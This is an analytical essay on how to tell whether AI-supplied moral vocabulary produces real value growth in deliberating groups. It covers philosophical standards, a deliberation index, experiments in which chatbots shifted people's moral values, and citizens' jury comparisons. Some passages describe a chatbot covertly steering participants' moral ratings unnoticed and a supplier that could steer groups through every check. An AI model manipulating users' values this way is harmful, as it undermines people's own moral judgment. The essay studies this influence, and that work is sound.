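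He compares morality to athletic fitness. Someone who wants to become as fit as possible learns that a marathon runner and a 100-metre sprinter need different bodies. She can't find out by further study which of them is really fit, but she can still choose one kind of fitness and train for it seriously, knowing that other athletes will reasonably choose the other.

Gloor thinks a person partly discovers her ideal values and partly creates them. By reflecting, she may discover, for example, that one of her principles has an awkward consequence she had never noticed. But she also has to decide how to set up her reflection, which considerations to trust and when to stop, and someone else could decide differently without making a mistake. If she waits for the answer to become obvious, she may wait for ever. Gloor still thinks that people with a poor grasp of the options should keep an open mind,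 since they could gain a lot and have no conviction to abandon. So in the dementia test, a participant who nursed her father for ten years and won't give up her view isn't necessarily reflecting worse than a student who changes his mind twice in an afternoon.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about humanity as a whole. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection works like this, groups that deliberate for an afternoon may agree because they haven't reflected long enough for their views to diverge.

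AI advice would remove some disagreements. People who differ about euthanasia because they expect different consequences might agree once they had better forecasts. A good adviser could point out obvious errors of logic. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to pick different advisers, with different training and personalities, and to give them different instructions. Some people would want advice only on how to act on the values they already have.

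They also consider what different theories of morality imply about convergence. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, people's beliefs are more likely to converge, but the truth may turn out to be so strange that people don't want to act on it. If there are no such truths, there is little reason, in their view, to expect convergence, because too many choices remain open. Two people could both become utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest. They could also differ about how much weight to give intuitions against a simple theory, or how far to let reflection take them from their starting views.

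It is unclear how much of this applies to Ruth. Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, and they think very few possible futures would qualify. Agreeing on whether a woman should get antibiotics is much easier, and groups could do it while disagreeing about almost everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill also don't say that people who diverge have all done equally well. Their argument does give us less reason to expect good reflection to produce agreement, and therefore less reason to treat disagreement as a sign that someone reflected badly.

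If the organisers don't judge growth by agreement, they need another measure. They have no correct answers to mark people against, unlike the researchers in the AlphaZero study.

### Whether the change removed an error

The philosopher Charles Taylor suggests comparing two outlooks by looking at the move between them. In one of his examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that people can't resent someone they love. Once he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is sure that he loves her. He knows his new view is better because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he would have to become confused again to go back. He doesn't need an independent measure of love to know this.

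Suppose a group first says that the doctors should follow Ruth's instructions because she no longer has a life she values. Someone asks how they know. The group realises that they inferred it because she doesn't recognise her children, and that her pleasure in the garden and the radio counts against it. They move to V. To move back by the same route, they would have to forget that she enjoys these things.

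Another group might move the opposite way for an equally good reason. It begins with V because its members think only a person's present wishes count. Then one of them mentions wills. They all think a dead woman's wishes about her house should bind her family, so they can't really believe that only present wishes count, and they decide that the instructions stand. Both groups have corrected a mistake, and they now disagree. If we judged them by agreement, we would have to say at least one of them had failed to grow.

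A third group also moves to V, but its members can't name anything they had got wrong. They used to say "Ruth refused treatment" and now say "the signer refused treatment for an absent party". If they were later given the continuity vocabulary and moved just as easily to a different verdict, Taylor's standard would give us no reason to call either move growth.

As before, people may use their new vocabulary to judge their old view, and count it as an error that they used to overlook the "absent party". The organisers should therefore give more weight to mistakes that a group can explain in the words it used at the start. "We assumed she was unhappy" passes this check, but "we ignored the successor" doesn't. This strict rule would have been unfair to Carmita Wood, whose friends needed a new phrase to say what was wrong. It may take time before anyone can explain a good concept's benefits to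 people who lack it.

### Growing into a value

Taylor's account also leaves out changes that don't correct anything. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to care about classical music. For now it puts her to sleep, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Her idea that the music is worth something is dim but not mistaken. She knows the idea is inadequate and works towards a proper understanding. Callard calls this aspiration.

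The student's reason for listening has two parts. One part appeals to the person she already is, such as the chocolate or the wish to please a teacher. The other belongs to the person she is trying to become, who would listen for the music's sake. At the start she can't say why the music is valuable, but this does not show that she is irrational or being manipulated. A better test is whether she treats her understanding as incomplete and tries to improve it.

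A participant given the care vocabulary might be in this position. He lives alone and at first takes "keepers" to mean relatives stuck with the work, but he suspects that the people who use the word see something more in it. He is doing what Callard's student does if he asks other members about their families, finds cases the definition doesn't fit and later visits an uncle in a care home, but not if he only repeats that Ruth's keepers know best. The organisers could ask everyone what they still don't understand about their new concepts, and weeks later see who has tried to find out.

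Callard's account can also apply to Ruth herself. Before her illness advances, she could volunteer in a home for people with dementia and try to see whether their lives contain something she has missed. If she came to appreciate an afternoon in the garden as they do, and tore up her instructions, that would be growth by Callard's standard. The change the disease causes is different, because Ruth doesn't work towards it. This doesn't settle whether doctors should treat her, since a person's wishes may have authority over her treatment even if she didn't grow into them.

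The main drawback is that this kind of growth can take years, as when someone learns to love music or what it means to care for a parent. In an afternoon's test, researchers might mistake the early, clumsy stages of aspiration for confusion, or for deference to whoever supplied the concept.

### Whether reasons and preferences go together

The organisers can calculate how well a group reasons using the Deliberative Reason Index, devised by the political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri. The index assumes that in a group that reasons well, the more similarly two members see the issue, the more similar their preferences should be. A group can therefore score well even when its members disagree about what to do.

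Each member rates or ranks a set of considerations and separately ranks the options for action. For every pair of members, researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations, r, and one for the options, q. If the pair's reasons and preferences fit together perfectly, r and q are equal. On a graph of q against r, the pair's distance from the line where they are equal is |r − q|/√2. The researchers average these distances and rescale them so that a perfect fit scores 1. In its basic form, the index works out as:

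index = 1 − 2 × (average of |r − q|)

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe rank four considerations in Ruth's case: her comfort, control over one's own life, the burden on the family, and keeping one's word. Ana ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and Ben ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. Their ranks differ by 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. The usual rank correlation formula for four items gives r = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The group then ranks four options: hospital treatment, antibiotics at home, comfort care only, and leaving it to the family.

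The table shows two possible outcomes of the exercise. In the first, all three rank the options identically, although their considerations have less in common. In the second, Chloe's ranking of the considerations is the reverse of Ana's, and her ranking of the options is the reverse of the one Ana and Ben share.

| Pair | All agree: r | q | Gap | Chloe disagrees: r | q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
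| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average gap | | | 0.53 | | | 0.13 |
| Index | | | −0.07 | | | 0.73 |

The group that agrees scores −0.07 and the group that splits scores 0.73. People can have good but different reasons for the same action, so it would be odd to mark the first group down for its low score. The index is more useful as a measure of change. If a group's score rises between the first private answers and the last, its members' preferences have come to fit their reasons better, whichever way they voted. A fall would suggest that something other than the listed considerations was influencing their preferences. The list has to include the considerations that matter in every arm, or the arms' scores won't be comparable.

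### Following reasons or following advice

A group's reasons and preferences could fit together either because the reasons changed people's minds or because people adopted a verdict and then found reasons for it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people respond to moral advice from AI. It reports three experiments that gave people in the UK everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked their answers on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

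In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed the author was a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system, but the supposed author had no detectable effect on how much the advice shifted their answers.

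The second experiment measured 490 people before and after the advice. They first tried AdviceAI, which was secretly GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated its advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same selfish or altruistic advice on a dilemma. The two kinds of advice moved people about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been helpful and about 29 points apart when it had been useless. The difference between these effects could easily be chance.

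So people were responding to something in the advice itself, and the third experiment tried to find out what. AdviceAI advised 663 people to take the selfish option and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price. People who got no reasons moved about 7 points towards the advice. Those who got good reasons didn't move detectably further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if it does. They find this worrying because someone who defers in this way doesn't gain any moral understanding.

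The result casts doubt on finding growth in the transcripts, but it is less clear than it looks. Judging by the averages, people who got good reasons moved roughly 10 points and those who got none moved 7, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. The version without reasons also reminded people that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason for the selfish option, so some of them may have been responding to a reason too.

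A vocabulary contains no recommendation, so participants in the proposed test have less to defer to, but they might still sense which conclusion a glossary favours and follow it. The organisers could adapt the third experiment by giving some groups only the terms, without definitions or examples, and others the same terms with absurd definitions. If groups that saw only the words "successor" and "absent party" moved to V as often as groups with the full glossary, the sound of the words would probably explain more of the shift than the ideas behind them.

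They could also test a group's stated reason by taking it away. If a group says that Ruth's instructions don't bind because her later self had no say in them, they could tell it that a court-appointed advocate argued hard for her later self when Ruth signed. A group that had relied on that reason should now hesitate, or explain why an advocate isn't enough. If it votes for V as confidently as before and immediately gives a new reason, the first one probably wasn't what persuaded it.

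### A well-steered group could pass

One objection is that a skilful supplier could get a group through all of these checks. It could persuade people that they had been confused when they hadn't, then offer to resolve the confusion. It could encourage the kind of patient effort that Callard admires, as a cult does with its recruits. A group whose members have all learned the same considerations and the same conclusion has r = 1 and q = 1 for every pair, so it scores 1 on the Deliberative Reason Index. A supplier that anticipates the advocate can give the group an answer to it beforehand. Nobody has to intend this, since a system could learn to do it because people reward explanations that make them feel they have understood something.

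The objection is sound for a single group. But parallel groups are useful even to people who don't care whether the groups agree, because the other groups show what similar people noticed when they had different words. The organisers can then compare how people changed as well as what they concluded.

| Standard | How a steered group could pass | What the other arms can check |
|---|---|---|
| The change removed an error | The supplier described a reasonable view as a mistake | Whether people who began with the same view recognise the mistake in plain words |
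| People are growing into a value | They are working hard to please the supplier | Whether they take an interest in cases from other arms that don't suit their concept |
| Reasons and preferences fit | Everyone learned the same reasons and verdict | Which considerations other groups raised and this one never mentioned |
| People followed reasons | The supplier prepared them for the expected questions | Whether they can answer objections that come from another vocabulary |

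The considerations that a group never raises may be the most informative. If groups with the parties vocabulary never mention Ruth's children while every other arm discusses them at length, the vocabulary probably led them to overlook the children. Once reminded, those groups might still decide that the children don't matter here, but that is better than never having considered them.

Disagreement between groups helps the organisers judge how people have changed, because a group that reached the opposite verdict will usually supply the best objections. The organisers could translate each group's strongest argument into everyday language and give it to a group that disagrees. They would then look at whether the second group answers the argument, changes its view or repeats its own terms.

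Assessing how groups changed requires more judgement from the organisers than counting votes for V, because someone has to decide whether a group removed a real error or answered an objection. Judges who favour V may be quicker to see an error in the groups that started out against it. It would help to pair judges who hold opposite views on Ruth's case and report how often they disagree. But neither the pairing nor the comparison between groups would reveal a consideration that every vocabulary leaves out, because no group would raise it. How likely such an omission is depends on whether different AI systems influence people in different ways.

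## Do different AI systems pull people's values in different directions?

If AI systems pull people's values in different directions, a consideration that one vocabulary leaves out will probably appear in another, and agreement between the arms will be informative. If the systems all pull the same way, extra arms add little. This is the first factual question on which supporters of the three views disagree, and two experiments from 2026 bear directly on it. In one, two versions of the same AI system moved people in different directions because researchers had given them different instructions. In the other, systems from three companies with the same instructions moved people in much the same direction.

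### One model with two sets of instructions

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from duties, which forbid some actions no matter how much good they would do. They instructed another to reason from consequences and favor whichever action does most for people's overall well-being. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas once more without AI.

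Someone who refuses to harm one person for the greater good may have a strong sense of duty, or may simply not care much about the greater good. To separate the two, ten of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that would do more good than damage, and the other ten describe a similar act with too little benefit to justify it. In an invented pair, someone could break a man's arm to stop him from blowing up a school, or to stop him from spraying paint on it. A person who cares about consequences will treat these cases differently, while a person with a strong sense of duty will tend to refuse in both. If L is the share of low-benefit harms that a person rejects and H is the share of high-benefit harms she rejects, the standard formulas are:

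consequence score = L − H

duty score = H / (1 − consequence score)

Suppose she rejects eight of the ten low-benefit harms and six of the ten high-benefit ones. Her consequence score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and her duty score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If she later rejects nine of the low-benefit harms and three of the high-benefit ones, her consequence score rises to 0.6 but her duty score is still 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so she gives more weight to outcomes and the same weight to duties as before.

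The table shows the average scores on a common scale, where zero is roughly the average of all the scores.

| Score | Version people talked with | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | Consequence | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence | Duty | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence | Consequence | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each version raised the score that matched its instructions and left the other roughly unchanged. Lyu and colleagues express the gaps between the two groups as d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically differ. Right after the discussions, the gaps were d = 0.90 on duty and d = 0.98 on consequences. With a d of 0.90, a randomly chosen person who had talked with the duty version would have a higher duty score than a randomly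 chosen person from the other group about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 on duty and 0.73 on consequences, which correspond to about 65 and 70 per cent.

Lyu and colleagues think the effects lasted because people had internalised the arguments and weren't just going along with the system. That may be right, but people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered. The researchers also conclude that the consequence version's effect was more stable, because only the duty version's effect fell significantly between the last two measurements. But the falls, 0.23 and 0.16, are too similar to support much of a contrast. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three stages, which could distort the comparison if people were more likely to leave when they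 disliked their version.

### From dilemmas to policies

The second study added a control condition in which people judged the dilemmas alone. It had 274 participants, all in the United States. Compared with the control group, people who talked with the duty version had higher duty scores (d = 0.77) and lower consequence scores (d = −0.75). People who talked with the consequence version had higher consequence scores (d = 0.67) and about the same duty scores. So both versions moved people away from where they would have been without AI, in different directions.

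Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, assisted dying, restrictions on gun ownership and the death penalty, on a seven-point scale. Neither version had discussed these policies with anyone. The duty version appeared to lower people's support for 10 of the policies, and their willingness to vote for all 11, by raising their sense of duty. Most of these drops were between 0.2 and 0.5 points. People became less favourable to both abortion rights and gun restrictions, so they had not simply moved left or right. The researchers suggest that someone with a strong sense of duty sees a new policy as an action that might break a moral rule, and so thinks it safer to leave things alone.

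The consequence version had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because two people who care about outcomes can still expect different outcomes from the same law.

These policy figures are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than a plain difference between conditions. The researchers estimate how much a version raised the duty score and how much lower support tends to be among people with higher duty scores, then multiply the two. Overall support in the duty condition could have fallen by less than that if the version also influenced people in other ways. Since the researchers didn't assign the duty scores directly, people with high scores may have opposed the policies for some other reason.

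Still, the study gives organisers of a parallel test a reason to compare value rankings as well as verdicts. Two groups could both come to care more about consequences and yet disagree about Ruth, because one thinks her days in the garden are good and the other thinks they are mostly confusion. So a group's verdicts might look unchanged even though its vocabulary had changed what every member cared about.

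### Three companies with one set of instructions

Rahman and colleagues gave the same instructions to AI systems from different companies. Each dilemma set a person's own interests against their ties to others. In one, a 23-year-old has signed a lease on a home two hours away, but pays half the family's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. In another, a man must choose between a better job in a different city and staying where his partner wants to live.

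Fifty people talked with GPT-5.4, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, and people then typed whatever they liked for up to ten minutes. The other 50 participants read the fixed text, which restated the considerations in the dilemma and added none.

The questionnaire measured how much priority people gave to personal values, such as independence, new experience, achievement and power, compared with social ones, such as security, tradition and concern for others. People in all four conditions began slightly on the social side. Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked with ChatGPT moved 0.43 points towards personal values on a six-point scale, those who talked with Claude moved 0.38, and those who talked with Gemini moved 0.31. These effects (d between 0.37 and 0.51) were smaller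 than those of the two instructed versions of GPT-4o, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had been told not to advocate any values or recommend anything.

By the next task, the people who had talked with a system no longer differed from those who had read the fixed text. About 60 per cent of the first group's change remained, but the second group had also drifted towards personal values and more or less caught up. Perhaps advising strangers on several such dilemmas has this effect on anyone, or perhaps the AI-written text had a slower influence of its own. It is unclear which, because every condition in the study included AI text.

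### Directions on the value circle

Two groups of people can move equally far towards personal values but in different directions. For example, one may come to care more about achievement and the other more about independence. To compare directions, the researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of values, which places compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite each other. Openness to change is at 0 degrees, self-transcendence (concern for others) at 90, conservation (security and tradition) at 180, and self-enhancement (achievement and power) at 270. The direction for personal values as a whole is 315 degrees, halfway between self-enhancement and openness.

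The average changes in the four scores give a point with two coordinates:

x = (change in openness − change in conservation) / 2

y = (change in self-transcendence − change in self-enhancement) / 2

The distance of this point from the centre is the size of the change, and its angle is the direction. Suppose openness rises by 0.2 and conservation falls by 0.2, while self-enhancement rises by 0.35 and self-transcendence falls by 0.35. Then x is 0.2 and y is −0.35, so the change has a size of about 0.40 and a direction of about 300 degrees. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the change in people who talked with ChatGPT.

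| Condition | Size of change | Direction | 95 per cent interval for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 300° | 280° to 326° |
| Claude | 0.39 | 298° | 280° to 316° |
| Gemini | 0.36 | 290° | 269° to 311° |
| Fixed text | 0.15 | 17° | 325° to 67° |

The three systems' directions were all within 10.4 degrees of each other, but each direction is uncertain by about 20 degrees either way because there were only 50 people in each condition. A rough calculation from the intervals in the table suggests that the true difference between ChatGPT and Gemini could be as large as 40 degrees. If two groups each moved 0.4 points in directions 40 degrees apart, they would end up 0.27 points from each other, which is not trivial compared with a change of 0.4.

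The researchers also shuffled the company labels among the participants many times and recalculated the directions. Only 22 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap as small as 10.4 degrees, so even if it made no difference which company's system people used, chance alone would usually have spread the directions further apart. The closeness of the three figures is therefore partly luck. But the study does rule out a large difference. If one of the systems had pushed people towards social values as firmly as the others pushed them towards personal ones, its direction would have been near 135 degrees, far outside all three systems' intervals.

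### Moving the same way without becoming more alike

The participants' values shifted in much the same direction, but remained roughly as far apart as before. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's pattern of values was from the average for their condition, and found no sign that people came to rank their values in the same order. By the last task, those who had talked with a system differed less in how sharply they placed some values above others, but they still disagreed about which values came first.

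People's advice also stayed varied. When the researchers mapped all 200 pieces of advice from the middle task by meaning, the dilemma accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the map and the condition for 0.6 per cent. Each person's advice drew on their own conversation with the system, but how much they took from it did not explain how far their values moved. The reason their values moved in a common direction is still unknown.

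Such a shift could produce false convergence in the proposed test. Suppose 45 per cent of the people in every arm favour V, and most of the rest are nearly undecided. If each system moves everyone slightly towards V, the majority could change in most groups, and every arm would return the same verdict. The members' views would be no closer together than before, and they might have learned nothing about Ruth. The private scores from 0 to 100 would reveal this, because they would show a small shift by nearly everyone instead of a large change by a few.

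Rahman and colleagues suspect that people moved towards personal values because AI models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which give more weight to autonomy and achievement, but they did not test this. Kirgis's results, which come from earlier models, only partly support it. The models' leniency about disloyalty and disobedience fits a move away from social values, but their harshness about cruelty and unfairness might be expected to move people towards concern for others. Kirgis also found that models from the same company tended to cluster together, with OpenAI's rating disloyalty especially leniently. Such differences between systems did not produce noticeably different effects on people, so organisers can't predict how a supplier's model will affect participants' values by giving it a moral questionnaire.

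### A chatbot that pushes people both ways

A third experiment shows that a single system can also pull different people in opposite directions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. Participants then chatted with a bot for five minutes. The bot had instructions to make them more lenient if they had rated an act above 5, and stricter if they had rated it below 5. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings of other acts hardly changed when people chatted about neutral subjects instead, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

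This bot always pushed towards the middle, but extreme ratings often move that way anyway when people rate something again. The average for the neutral chats would not reveal such a drift, because it mixes high ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. If they are right, a comparison of averages could miss a lot of steering. An AI system that adapts to each user might make half the people in a group stricter and the other half more lenient without changing the group's average. The organisers would have to look at how each person changed and whether the change depended on where that person started.

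The participants gave no sign of noticing the influence. They found the persuasive bot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets, and liked both about equally. In Rahman and colleagues' study, too, people's opinions of the system they used did not reliably predict how far their values moved.

### When the label says "human"

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies comparing the influence of AI and human advisers, and none of them found a meaningful difference. In the first, 1,168 German-speaking participants read dilemmas with two or three sentences of advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert on morality. Advice based on duty multiplied the odds of a duty-based choice by 1.75 with the AI label and by 1.78 with the human one. If half the people would have made that choice without advice, about 64 per cent would make it with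 advice. Advice based on consequences had almost no effect under either label.

However, ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, so the study shows that the label made little difference but leaves open whether advice written by people would have had the same influence. The label's small effect is mildly reassuring about blinding in the proposed test, since groups that guess their glossary came from an AI system may not respond to it very differently. The study doesn't help predict how the human-vocabulary arm would compare with the AI arms.

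The failure of the consequence-based advice is harder to interpret. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the consequence version did change how people judged dilemmas. The length of the exchange may explain the difference, since those participants had a whole conversation with it about each dilemma, while Wolff's read a few sentences. The measures also differed. Wolff counted choices and did not separate concern for consequences from a weak sense of duty.

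In another of the studies, 361 people received advice from an "AI" and a "human" at the same time. Most people followed the advice when the two agreed. When they conflicted, people showed no general preference for either source, and chose based on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed. ChatGPT had again written both sides, so any agreement came from a single system, which the participants had no way of knowing. People who compare answers from several chatbots are in a similar position if the systems share most of their training.

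### How far these studies are from the proposed test

Participants in all of these experiments answered individually. Group discussion might weaken a system's influence, because other members raise points the system did not. It might also strengthen that influence, if the system has already moved most members slightly in the same direction and they then reassure one another. Individual results can't show which would happen more often.

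The exchanges were short as well. Rahman and colleagues allowed ten minutes of conversation, and Teng and colleagues allowed five minutes for each scenario. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiments discussed 20 dilemmas but averaged only two or three exchanges on each. The longest follow-up was about two weeks. Someone who talks with the same system every day for a year might move much further, or might learn to recognise its habits and discount them.

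None of the systems was asked to teach people new concepts. Everybody already knew about duties, consequences, careers and families, and the conversations mainly changed how much weight people gave to them. A new term such as "carry-over" might have a more lasting effect, because people could apply it to cases the supplier never mentioned. Or it might have less effect than a familiar idea, because people have to understand a concept before it can influence them. Either way, these experiments measure a different kind of influence from the one the proposed test is about.

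### How the three sides can read the results

People who treat agreement between the arms as evidence of value growth need arms that could have disagreed. Experiments with two versions of GPT-4o suggest this is possible. Both versions came from the same model, but their different instructions left people nearly a full standard deviation apart. If organisers gave the arms vocabularies from traditions that far apart and the arms still agreed on V, it would be hard to dismiss the agreement as inevitable.

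The three-company study is harder for them to explain. All three systems moved people the same way, and the difference from the fixed text had disappeared by the next task, so it would be odd to call the result growth. They could reply that a real test would ask for a considered verdict and measure it again weeks later. They could also suggest that the conversations helped people notice the needs of someone seeking advice under pressure from his family, such as the 23-year-old carer. That would improve the advice about him, but it wouldn't explain why participants then said they cared more about their own achievement.

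The three-company study fits the view that agreement mostly reflects shared causes, since people who hold that view would expect systems that tend to make the same mistakes to also shift values in the same direction. But the evidence for a common cause is a good deal weaker than the small angle between the directions suggests. If three unrelated systems each moved people in a random direction around the circle, all three directions would fall within 10.4 degrees of each other only about once in 400 times. However, the dilemmas all set personal interests against social ones, so any conversation about them was likely to move people toward one or the other. If both were equally likely, three unrelated systems would all move people the same way a quarter of the time.

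We also don't know that the common cause was the systems' training. The researchers chose the instructions and the opening question, and used the same ones for all three systems. The question asked for the main things worth weighing, which may have led the systems to list interests that participants would otherwise have overlooked. The experiments with GPT-4o give some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the instructions determined which way people moved while the underlying model stayed the same.

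For people who judge growth by how someone changed, the most troubling fact is that chance decided the direction of the change. A person who talked with the duty version came to care more about duties, but would probably have come to care more about consequences if randomly assigned to the other version. People in either group might still have learned something, since each version could have pointed out a consideration they had neglected. We can't tell from the scores whether they learned or merely deferred. Nor can we tell from the fact that the changes lasted, because the bot that made some ratings stricter and others more lenient also had lasting effects. Letting people talk with the second version after the first, as in the swap phase, would help to distinguish learning from deference.

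The two main experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't settle whether a system's instructions matter more than which company built it. A single study could settle this by testing each of the three companies' systems with the duty instructions and, separately, with the consequence instructions. If people's values followed the instructions whichever company's system they used, the organisers of a parallel test should look for systems with different moral outlooks and worry less about who built them. The same study could include people who discuss the dilemmas for ten minutes with another person. Without that comparison, it remains possible that talking over a stranger's problem with anyone would have produced the same move towards personal values.

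## How much can groups without AI tell us?

The no-AI arm tests whether ordinary discussion would have had the same effect as an AI vocabulary, but the three views disagree about how much the organisers can learn from it. For people who treat agreement as evidence of value growth, a no-AI arm that also reaches V is especially valuable, because no AI system supplied its concepts. People who suspect that shared causes explain the agreement doubt that any group is still free of AI's influence. People who look at how each group changed worry that a group without a concept may miss what the concept would have helped it notice.

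Two groups that get the same treatment won't reach identical conclusions. Until the organisers know how much such groups usually differ, they can't tell whether a difference between two arms is due to the treatments.

### Juries that heard the same case twice

Some of the best figures on this come from citizens' juries, which are panels of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the wider population, who spend several days questioning expert witnesses and discussing a public issue. Tully's *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* describes two juries that met in Greater Manchester in January 2016. Each had 17 members and spent three days with the same facilitators and the same five witnesses. They considered whether a National Health Service body should be allowed to link patients' hospital and GP records, with names removed, for research and other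 purposes beyond the patients' own care.

| Vote | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the NHS body create the records? | 17 yes, 0 no | 13 yes, 4 no |
| Should it only publish its plans, or give patients a choice? | 8 publish, 9 choice | 5 publish, 12 choice |
| If patients have a choice, should they opt out or opt in? | 16 opt out, 1 opt in | 12 opt out, 5 opt in |

The majorities were on the same side each time, though once by a single vote. *Health Data on Trial*, a summary by the Health eResearch Centre, which helped fund the project, calls the conclusions "similar (but not the same)". Even within one jury, the answer depended on when and how the organisers asked. On the second day, four members of jury 2 voted against creating the records. At the end of the third day, nobody in either jury chose "no" on a private questionnaire that also offered the options of creating the records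 with an opt-out or an opt-in.

Members also said privately, before and after, which organisations should have access to the records. The table shows how many said yes.

| Who would use the records | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| NHS staff studying prescribing | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
| University staff studying prescribing | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
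| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| A private company comparing deaths after surgery | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
| An insurance company setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| A drug company considering research on a new drug | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |

By the end, the two juries' majorities agreed on five of the seven questions. They disagreed about local authorities and the private company, both of which jury 1 would have admitted and jury 2 would have refused. The organisers of a parallel test would care more about how support changed within each jury, and those changes differed considerably. Support for local authorities rose by six members in jury 1 but stayed level in jury 2, where three members moved in each direction. Averaged over the seven questions, the two juries' changes differed by 2.9 members, or 17 percentage points.

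Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Commercial use of health data*, report a second pair of juries, from November 2016. One jury of 18 met in Manchester and another in York a week later. Each spent four days considering eight uses of anonymous patient data. The table again shows how many jurors found each use acceptable before and after.

| Use of the data | Manchester | York |
|---|---|---|
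| Helping paramedics to recognise strokes | 15 → 17 | 15 → 18 |
| Finding frail elderly patients who need more care | 16 → 9 | 14 → 13 |
| Improving care for alcohol-related problems | 12 → 13 | 11 → 16 |
| Planning for demand on emergency departments | 13 → 10 | 13 → 13 |
| A drug company's study of diabetes prescriptions | 8 → 13 | 10 → 14 |
| Software that learns to diagnose sepsis | 8 → 15 | 5 → 15 |
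| A fitness app | 2 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| A chain of health clubs | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

These juries ended closer together, with an average gap of 1.5 members, or 8 points, but their changes still differed by 15 points on average. The changes differed most on the plan for frail elderly patients, where six people in Manchester went from yes to no and nobody in York did. One Manchester juror had come to see the service as intrusive and hard on old people's pride, and another asked whether it was pointless when the NHS had no money.

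The juries' reasons differed more than their verdicts. Manchester's strongest objections to the first four uses were that there might be no funding to act on the findings and that some communities might suffer stigma. York's were that the public might not know about or support the uses and that linked records might leak, with funding third. Both juries had heard the same witnesses, so if two arms agreed on V for different reasons, organisers couldn't assume that the vocabularies had caused the difference.

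The comparison between juries also depends on how finely the organisers divide the answers. Connected Health Cities (2017), the health programme that commissioned these juries, reports that four people in Manchester and nine in York thought the safeguards for the first four uses were "certainly" sufficient. Including those who said "probably" raises the figures to 18 and 16, which makes the juries look almost identical.

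The York jury wasn't a perfect repeat. Its members came from a different region, and several jurors thought the questioning of witnesses sounded rehearsed, particularly the second time. NIHR ARC-GM's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* describes three later juries, held online in 2021. Each recruited 18 people and used the same design, facilitators and witnesses. Across all three, 77 per cent of jurors very much supported the decision to introduce OpenSAFELY, a secure system for research on health records, and 38 per cent very much supported a national store of Covid data. The juries were broadly in favour of continuing both. But these percentages pool the votes, so they don't show whether one jury differed from the other two.

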